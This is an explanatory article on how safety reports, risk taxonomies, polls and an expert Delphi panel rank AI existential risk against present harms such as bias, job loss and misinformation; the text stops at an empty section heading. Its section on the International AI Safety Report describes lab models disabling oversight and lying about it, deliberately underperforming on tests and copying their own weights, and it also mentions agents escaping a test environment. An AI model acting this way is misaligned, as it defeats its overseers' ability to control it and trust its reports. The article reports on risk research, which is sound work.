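# How reviews and surveys rank existential risk from AI among its other harms to society

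## What does it mean to rank existential risk against AI's other harms?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or leave people alive but permanently and drastically limit their future. Researchers also attribute other harms to AI, including biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Reviewers and pollsters now list all of these harms together, but their rankings differ. Much of the disagreement arises because they ask different questions, such as which harm is most likely or which would be worst.

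### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, quotes his original definition, an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both halves and added the word "premature" to the first. The word matters because the catastrophe is dying out early. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down.

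The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes, one of which is extinction. In the other three, humanity stagnates forever short of what he calls technological maturity (roughly, the most economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly reach), reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair, or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects. The Alignment Forum entry gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example of an existential catastrophe that need not kill everyone. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks with some exasperation what could be "similarly" bad to extinction. Bostrom's other three classes are one answer, but only for someone who agrees that losing humanity's potential is comparably bad.

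Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk because it covers only outcomes in which every human dies. A consistent respondent should therefore give existential risk at least as high a probability as extinction risk, and a survey about one does not measure the same thing as a survey about the other.

Catastrophic harm is very large harm short of extinction, and researchers draw the line in different places. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* separates "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones. Other researchers set numerical limits. According to NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked experts about harm that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion within five years. Even at $1 million per life, a million deaths come to $1 trillion, ten times the financial limit. A million people is about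 one in 8,000 of those now alive, so an event can pass either test and still be nowhere near extinction.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily get control back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count it among three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI. In the outcome they describe, AI systems far more intelligent than people would decide humanity's future. NDTV reports a smaller episode, in which hundreds of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI firm. Those agents acted outside human direction, but whether the episode counts as loss of control also depends on how quickly people could stop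 them. The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. An irreversible loss of that kind could be existential even if nobody died.

Present harms are those already observed, such as biased decisions, surveillance and job loss. She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored* recounts that in 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial face-recognition systems and found stark racial and gender disparities, with darker-skinned women faring badly. Such an error becomes a biased decision once a police force or an employer acts on it. Police use the same technology for surveillance when they run it over a street camera and check everyone who walks past. Job loss can occur when a translation agency gives its first drafts to a language model and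 lets half its translators go. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* points out that harms of this sort do not depend on AI ever becoming powerful enough to displace or eliminate humans.

### Four things a ranking can order

"Biggest danger" is an ambiguous phrase. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), an article from Washington State's public affairs channel, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, gives that title to "capture and centralized control of AI". He might mean that it is the likeliest harm, or that it would be the worst, or that it worries him most, or that lawmakers should deal with it first. These are four separate claims:

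- Likelihood is the probability that a harm happens within a stated period.
- Severity is how bad it would be if it did happen.
- Concern is how much a person says it worries them.
- Priority is the claim that one risk should get more of the next unit of money, attention or law than another.

An invented example shows how much these rankings can differ. Suppose a panel considers three things AI might cause in the next ten years: faked news stories that swing a national election, a rise of five percentage points in a rich country's unemployment rate, and the death of every human. The panel estimates how likely each is and scores how bad it would be. A pollster then asks the public which of the three worry them a great deal, and a finance ministry scores how much good it could do by spending another $10 million on each.

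| Invented measure | Misinformation | Job loss | Extinction | Order, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (chance within ten years) | 90% | 60% | 1% | Misinformation, job loss, extinction |
| Severity (0 to 100) | 20 | 30 | 100 | Extinction, job loss, misinformation |
| Concern (share of public very worried) | 45% | 60% | 25% | Job loss, misinformation, extinction |
| Priority (good done by the next $10 million, 0 to 10) | 8 | 1 | 5 | Misinformation, extinction, job loss |

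All four rankings in the example differ, and nobody has made a mistake. The panel thinks a swung election is more likely than job losses but less bad. The public still worries most about jobs, because people can picture losing their own pay and few expect to be fooled themselves. A person can also think extinction is the worst outcome imaginable and seldom worry about it.

The priority row is the least intuitive. Job loss drops to last place because this ministry already spends billions on retraining, so another $10 million would make little difference. Misinformation comes first because the election authority has a cheap verification service ready but no money to run it. Once the ministry pays for that service, the next $10 million may do more good if spent on reducing extinction risk, which would change the top of the list even though the panel has not revised any probability or severity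 scores. So a ranking by priority needs facts about what money or law can achieve, which the first two rows don't contain.

The severity row is also misleading if read as a quantity, because it implies that four such rises in unemployment would be worse than the end of humanity, which hardly any panelist would accept. A scale with a ceiling can put extinction first, but it cannot show by how much. Bostrom avoids some of this by splitting severity into "scope", which is how many people and generations a risk affects, and "severity", which is how badly it affects them. With probability as a third variable, he concludes that existential risks are more serious than all others "for any fixed probability". In practice nobody thinks that extinction and misinformation are equally probable, so his result settles an order of severity and leaves the other three orders open.

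### Why the time horizon can reverse an order

A ranking involves two time horizons, the period in which the harm has to happen and how far into the future one counts the damage.

Which of two harms is more likely can depend on the time window. A harm with a steady 0.1% chance per year has about a 0.5% chance of happening over five years and about a 9.5% chance over a hundred. Another harm might have a 5% chance of happening in the next five years and none after that, such as one caused by a flaw in software that companies will soon retire. The second harm is more likely than the first over five years but less likely over a century. A longer window barely raises the probability of a harm that is already nearly certain, such as misinformation.

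Risks are unlikely to stay constant over time, and the period a survey asks about matters even more for AI because the dispute is largely about systems that do not exist yet. BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who said in 2023 that AI at that time was "nowhere near capable enough" for disaster scenarios. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes a September 2026 post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger takes extinction very seriously, but he too called the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and expects it to come from AI systems that improve themselves. The two men spoke three years apart about very different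 models, but neither thought the models of his day were the main extinction threat. A survey that asks about the next five years may therefore leave out part of what Hubinger fears, while one that asks about the next century includes it for everyone who thinks such systems will arrive at all.

The second use of a horizon goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He believed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw it between the two wars. If we count only the people alive at the time, most people are right, because the first difference is 99 times as many deaths as the second. But survivors of the 99% war could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is perhaps another billion years. If we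 count those descendants too, the difference between the two wars is larger, as Parfit believed.

Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, over a billion years, makes at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives of normal length. In another invented example, one risk is a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies, and the other is an even chance of a disaster that kills ten million people and from which the population recovers. Counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected loss of 800,000 lives for the first risk and five million for the second. Adding everyone due to be born in the next century, at roughly 130 million births a year, raises the first figure to about two million, still below the second. Adding all future generations, on Bostrom's figure, raises it to a trillion, so the first risk now ranks higher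 even though neither probability has changed.

That last step rests on two assumptions, which Bostrom states explicitly as a simplified case: the value of lives adds up, and a life counts the same whenever it occurs, whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who gives no weight to people who will never be born will accept only the smaller figures. Benthall grants that the exposure is enormous if one counts all human life until the sun burns out, but objects that the far likelier losses are more mundane. This objection is about likelihood, so it is compatible with Bostrom's point about severity.

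### How the dispute became public in 2023

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter urging AI companies to halt work on the next generation of systems. The sharper argument began on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

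In the terms above, this is a claim about priority, with no probability or time horizon. The sentence compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and does not mention bias or job loss, so on a strict reading the signatories did not rank extinction above any other harm from AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble that acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

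Many people still read the statement as setting existential risk against AI's other harms. Two weeks before it came out, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had already argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. Afterward, Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that she worried more about nearer-term risks, such as unfair automated decisions that nobody can contest. Matthew Warren, a cybersecurity professor, called the center's claim "all hype" in RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*.

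The best-known reply was *Nature*'s June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine pushes nations to compete for it, which suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both objections concern the effects of the talk and could hold even if the risk were real. But the editors' conclusion, as quoted in Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023), also contrasts "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which is a judgment about how likely the risk is. Price and Connelly objected to the editorial and described critics of this kind as wanting to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

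Others denied that anyone had to choose between present and future risks. Hendrycks told the BBC that people should not treat the two as opponents, because work on some of today's problems can help with later ones. Brauner and Chan argued much the same that August in their TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

The dispute intensified again in early September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger and other prominent researchers backed his warning. The replies resembled those of 2023. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse while AI was already doing harm. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker named misinformation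 among the serious risks and dismissed extinction.

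## Where do broad reviews of AI put existential risk?

Several institutions publish long reviews of AI's effects on society, from fraud and lost jobs to loss of control over AI. Most of the reviewers don't rank the risks by severity. But they have to choose which risks to cover, how to group and order them, and how many pages to give each, and readers easily mistake those choices for a ranking.

The length and order of a review's sections may not show how the reviewer ranks the risks. Suppose she opens with twelve pages on surveillance and closes with two paragraphs on extinction, under the heading "speculative issues". Most readers will conclude that she thinks surveillance matters more, though she never writes this. Only the word "speculative" is a judgment about the risk itself. Surveillance may fill twelve pages because researchers have published hundreds of studies of it, and extinction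 may come last because her chapters run from the present to the future.

### Deciding what to cover

Older surveys differ mainly in scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI covers existential risk late in a long list of topics, under "singularity" (the idea that AI might begin improving itself and far surpass human abilities). Two well-known taxonomies, which sort risks into categories, also differ in scope. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published one in 2022 for language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2023, Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues published an overview of catastrophic AI risks.

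*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted the risks in Weidinger's taxonomy and Hendrycks's overview into the same seven domains. Weidinger's taxonomy had entries in every domain except "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which includes the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals against human ones. Hendrycks's overview had entries in that domain and only two others, misuse and socioeconomic harm. Of the repository's 24 subdomains, Weidinger's taxonomy covered 13 and Hendrycks's overview covered six. They shared three: large-scale disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power.

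Weidinger covers discrimination but not AI escaping control, while Hendrycks covers loss of control and leaves out discrimination. These omissions may reflect the reviews' scope rather than a judgment about importance. Weidinger reviewed the language models of 2022, which could insult people or leak their data but could not resist a shutdown. Hendrycks reviewed catastrophic risks, which don't include unfair loan decisions, however many people they affect.

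The *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest thing to an official review, changed its scope between its first two editions. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started it to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI across society. The systemic risks included effects on labor markets, the environment, privacy and copyright. The edition also covered bias.

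Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, kept the three categories and the section on labor, which is now next to one on human autonomy. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. They explain that they now concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave fairness, privacy and human rights to other assessments, such as that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

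This is a division of labor between institutions and doesn't imply that privacy became less important within a year. The 2026 chapter on risks still covers present harms, and it begins with fraud and sexual images made of people without their consent, both of which are already common. But a minister who reads only this edition will find loss of control among eight risks and no section on bias.

### One risk among eight

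Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Loss of control is the sixth of its eight risks. It comes after four kinds of malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons) and unreliability, which is also classed as a malfunction. Risks to labor and autonomy come last. The risks are ordered by category, so loss of control's position doesn't show how serious the writers think it is.

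Loss of control takes up about eight of the roughly 51 pages on individual risks, more than any other risk, while labor gets five. These page counts are weak evidence of how severe Bengio and colleagues consider each risk. They say they chose subjects where scientific understanding is thinnest, because policymakers most need help there, and that has little to do with severity. A poorly understood risk also takes longer to explain. Readers already know what a layoff is, but listing the abilities that an AI system might use to escape control takes a full table.

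The heading "malfunctions" puts loss of control beside chatbots that invent facts, and it covers only part of what Bostrom meant by existential risk. The section is limited to what the edition calls active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Some scenarios of this sort appear under human autonomy, in a section that otherwise deals with weakened critical thinking and emotional dependence on chatbots. Weapons that people build with AI's help come under malicious use. The edition's full treatment of existential risk is therefore spread across all three categories.

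Bengio and colleagues report that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". They give no probability for such scenarios, but write that some experts find them implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention because so much is at stake. They call loss of control a risk "with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The paragraph on loss of control in their executive summary, the part a busy official is most likely to read, does not include the word "extinction".

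They break the likelihood into conditions instead. AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a place in the world where they had the access to do it. For the first two, the evidence comes mostly from laboratories:

- When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so.
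- In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.
- One model copied code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which the researchers had presented as its own, to new servers.

Outside such setups the models did worse. They could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud-computing companies require, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the combination of abilities needed for loss of control. They relied on research published before December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents attacked another AI firm. They were writing about cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the attack doesn't refute their conclusion, but the models they called "current" are now about a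 year old.

The section on labor can draw on present-day data. One estimate is that AI could perform or assist with the tasks of about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. National studies in the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, but researchers did find losses in particular occupations. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online labor platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Economists disagree about the future, much as the safety experts do. Some expect modest effects, while others think wages and employment could fall a great deal if AI comes to outperform people at nearly every task.

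### Measuring what has already happened

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), gathers data on the whole field in nine chapters: research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy, and public opinion. None of the chapter titles mentions existential risk or loss of control. The chapter closest to the subject, responsible AI, has about 45 pages, compared with 60 for the economy chapter.

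That chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), covers safety, fairness, transparency and governance. It reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms, logged 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The 55% rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporting. An incident database is a reasonable way to track fraud or wrongful arrests, but it can't record human extinction because no one would survive to report it. At best, it can record smaller failures that point towards that risk.

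Extinction risk is guesswork, but present harms are not well measured either. Stanford HAI also reports that the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. It cites research showing that improving one of these qualities can damage another, as when better privacy makes a system less fair, and it knows of no framework for settling such trade-offs. Ranking AI's harms by priority would therefore be difficult even if extinction were left out.

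Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), the last chapter, draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. Its headings are jobs, AI companions, trust and regulation, and extinction again has no heading of its own.

### Counting how often a risk comes up

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, compiled other people's lists of AI risks. They wanted to give companies, regulators, auditors and researchers a shared vocabulary, because people often use the same word for different things. A "privacy" risk, for instance, can be a chatbot leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens.

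The team found 17,288 records through database searches, reference lists and experts. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learns to put likely matches first. They then read 91 documents in full, of which 43 qualified, and later recommendations added 31 more. From these 74 documents they copied out 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording where they could.

The team then sorted the risks by cause and by kind of harm. The source documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, with the rest unclear or mixed. For kinds of harm, the team began with the six categories in Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy. Many risks did not fit, most often those about AI systems failing or escaping control, so the team added a seventh domain and revised the scheme until all the risks fit.

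"AI system safety, failures and limitations" comes last of the seven domains because the team's starting scheme had no category for it. More documents mention it than any other domain (78%), and it contains 26% of all the risks. The table lists the 24 subdomains, starting with the one that appears in the most documents.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all listed risks |
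|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 49% | 7% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 44% | 4% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 4% |
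| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% | 7% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
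| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Damage to the shared information environment | 16% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks (AI systems interacting badly) | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

The table has no row for extinction because it sorts harms by type of hazard, and many hazards could end in extinction. Fear of an AI-designed pandemic would fall under weapons, and fear of a superintelligence would fall under AI pursuing its own goals. That second row also includes much milder misbehavior, so its 49% is not evidence that 49% of frameworks mention existential risk. The 78% for the whole domain is even worse evidence, because much of that figure comes from concerns about systems that don't work well.

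Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture the likelihood or severity of any of the risks. A document counts once for a subdomain whether it covers the harm in one line or fifty pages, and whether its authors thought the harm certain or remote. Authors also include some risks for completeness. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of Bengio's two editions, covers some forms of malicious use even though there was evidence that they "may currently not be serious risks at all". It defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, neither of which is measured by counting mentions.

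The count also depends on which documents qualified. The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a paper solely about extinction or biased hiring was left out. Thirteen of the 74 documents deal with large language models, ten with generative AI, and only four with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work), and people who write about chatbots naturally list the harms that chatbots cause. The documents also overlap, and Weidinger is the first author of three.

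The ranking also depends on whether one counts documents or individual risks, and neither unit is the correct one. Discrimination ranks first by number of documents, but toxic content overtakes it by number of individual risks, possibly because authors often divide toxic content into hate speech, violence, pornography and so on. Multi-agent risks appear in about five documents yet make up 3% of all individual risks, or around ten per document. Competitive dynamics appear in three times as many documents but make up only 1% of individual risks.

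In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the severity of the same 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for the highest average rating, although they are 19th and 20th in the table.

The repository works better as a checklist. The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so a company that adopts a single existing framework will probably overlook two-thirds of what other researchers worry about. Even that use calls for some caution, because a single reviewer coded each risk and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

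### A list that does have numbers

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks global risks. The Forum polled over 1,300 people about 33 of them, from economic downturns to extreme weather. Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026) describes the respondents as leaders and experts, and reports that they considered the current year, the next two years and the next ten. They know a lot about business and government, but the Forum did not choose them for expertise in AI.

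"Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th on the two-year list and fifth on the ten-year list, the largest climb of any risk. Misinformation and disinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten, and cyber insecurity ranked sixth and eighth. Respondents expect AI's harms to become more severe over the decade, though the climb of 25 places does not show this by itself, because a risk's rank can also change when other risks rise or fall.

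We can infer very little about extinction from AI's fifth place. The Forum's discussion of AI covers labor markets, societies and global security, so respondents who imagine mass unemployment and those who imagine a machine takeover rate the same item, and nobody can separate their answers afterward. The Forum also lists misinformation and cyber insecurity as separate risks, though both now often involve AI. If it merged misinformation into the AI item, AI would probably rise sharply on the two-year list even if no respondent changed their mind. The Forum uses the word "existential" for environmental risks rather than AI, to explain why they stay at the top of the ten-year list.

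Also, the longest period offered is ten years, so a respondent who fears superintelligence but expects it in 2045 has no list to put it on.

Comparisons with earlier editions are more informative because they show how this group's attention has moved. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows only two technological risks in the top lists for 2022, with cyber insecurity seventh on the two-year list and "adverse tech advances" eighth on the ten-year list. By 2026, misinformation, AI and cyber insecurity held three of the top eight places on the ten-year list.

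### Why a consensus report describes disagreement

| Review | Who is behind it | Where extinction or loss of control appears | What it offers on likelihood or severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Independent experts, writing for policymakers, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies | Loss of control is the sixth of eight risks, under "malfunctions" | Severity up to extinction; no figure for likelihood |
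| Stanford HAI, AI Index 2026 | A university institute | In none of the nine chapter titles | Counts of past incidents |
| Slattery and colleagues | Academic researchers, writing for companies, regulators, auditors and other researchers | Across several of 24 subdomains | Neither; counts of mentions |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | A poll of over 1,300 leaders and experts | Somewhere inside "adverse outcomes of AI" | A rank by severity over two and ten years |

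Of the four, Bengio and colleagues come closest to answering how likely loss of control is, and their answer is that experts disagree. They could hardly have said anything else, given how they produced their report. Their senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who said the same year that AI was nowhere near capable enough for such scenarios. Government nominees, campaign groups and AI companies all reviewed drafts. Hinton and Narayanan can both accept that experts disagree about the likelihood, but they are much less likely to agree on a report that ranks loss of control first or last among AI's risks.

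A ranking by priority would also break the report's rule against specific policy recommendations, because it would amount to one.

It would also be hard to put a number on the disagreement. Suppose one expert sees an 80% chance that AI systems become able to undermine human control this century, a 50% chance that some would then tend to do it, and a 50% chance that somebody would give such a system the necessary access. Multiplying these gives 20%. A second expert puts the same three chances at 20%, 10% and 20%, which gives 0.4%. The ordinary average is about 10%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for probabilities that differ by large factors, is about 3%. To publish a single figure, a committee would have to choose between these two averages, even though neither expert believes either one.

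"Experts disagree" is therefore accurate but vague. It would be equally true if half of all experts thought extinction plausible or if one in fifty did, and whether they put the chance at one in five or one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues write that governments asked for the report so that institutions could act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". A ministry that tried to do this for loss of control would find a description of its severity but no estimate of its likelihood, not even a range.

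## What happens when experts rate many AI risks on one scale?

In three rounds between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge how much harm each of the 24 risks in Slattery's repository was likely to do by 2030, an estimate that most reviewers leave out. The experts scored biased decisions and AI pursuing its own goals on the same scale. There are at least three ways to rank their answers, but none shows how likely the panel thinks extinction is.

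### The panel and its task

A core team of five from the University of Queensland and FutureTech, a research group at MIT, designed the study and analyzed the answers. Many of the paper's 188 authors were also panelists. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the team reports that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

The team emailed people in its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted a form where anyone could volunteer. Panelists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

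A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and written reasons help people notice that they have misread a question. In the second and third rounds, panelists saw the comments and charts of everyone's ratings. One panelist revised their scores for competitive dynamics after other comments persuaded them that an AI race could cause severe harm by pushing developers to cut corners on safety. All three rounds were finished by 214 people.

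Panelists rated the severity only of risks in fields where they claimed expertise. Of the panelists, 163 claimed expertise in lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they considered each level in each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

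The team also asked who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The panel considered users and the public most vulnerable, and held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible. The team defined consensus on those two questions as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median, with most of them on the median itself. Each answer on severity was a spread of probabilities, so the team reported averages instead of testing for consensus. Even after three rounds, the panelists disagreed sharply about how many points to put on the top severity level.

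### The five levels of harm

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including injuries, property damage, discrimination and loss of privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate or severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
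| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | An authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in |

MIT FutureTech told panelists to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level any of those harms reached. A fraud that costs $200 billion and injures nobody would therefore count as catastrophic.

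The team averaged each spread of points into a single score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its share of the points and adding the results gives a mean severity of 2.55.

This average treats the five levels as equally far apart, although the maximum financial loss rises a hundredfold at each of the first few steps. A risk that is certain to do severe harm and a risk that is equally likely to do substantial or catastrophic harm both have a mean severity of 4. But the first can cost at most $10 billion, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion, because it has a 50% chance of causing at least $100 billion in losses.

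### What the panel predicted

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, then others useful for comparing existential risk with present harms.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
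| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or less | Over 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | Over 10% | 12% |
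| Discrimination | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Loss of privacy | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 3.44 or less | At least 5% | 5–10% |

The ranges follow from Saeri and colleagues' report that every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation and only five stayed above 10%. The figure for misalignment (AI acting against human goals or values) is its chance after mitigation plus the eight percentage points that mitigation removed. MIT FutureTech's interactive chart, *Severity Rankings*, shows the full spread for each risk.

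The categories "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap. The weapons category covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. The capabilities category covers abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon therefore belongs in both.

The five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The last three are familiar social harms, so the results give little support to the idea that ordinary policy will take care of such harms and leave only the exotic ones. Misalignment fell just below 10%.

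Mitigation lowered mean severity for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The team suggests that the risks with the highest starting figures fell furthest either because they are easier to reduce or because they had more room to fall. Room to fall can't be the whole explanation, because power centralization started higher than competitive dynamics but fell less, by about seven percentage points compared with about ten. Two panelists' comments may explain the difference. One thought developers could calm the race fairly cheaply, for example by forming a mutual insurance company and policing each other through it. The other pointed out that safety measures do nothing about market power and that antitrust cases move slowly.

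Still, the two columns measure the value of mitigation only roughly. The team kept its description of "pragmatic" efforts short to avoid steering the panel, and acknowledges that panelists may have imagined quite different policies. It also didn't ask which measures work or what they cost. As the team says, the study ranks perceived danger, although its title includes the word "prioritization".

### Three orders from one panel

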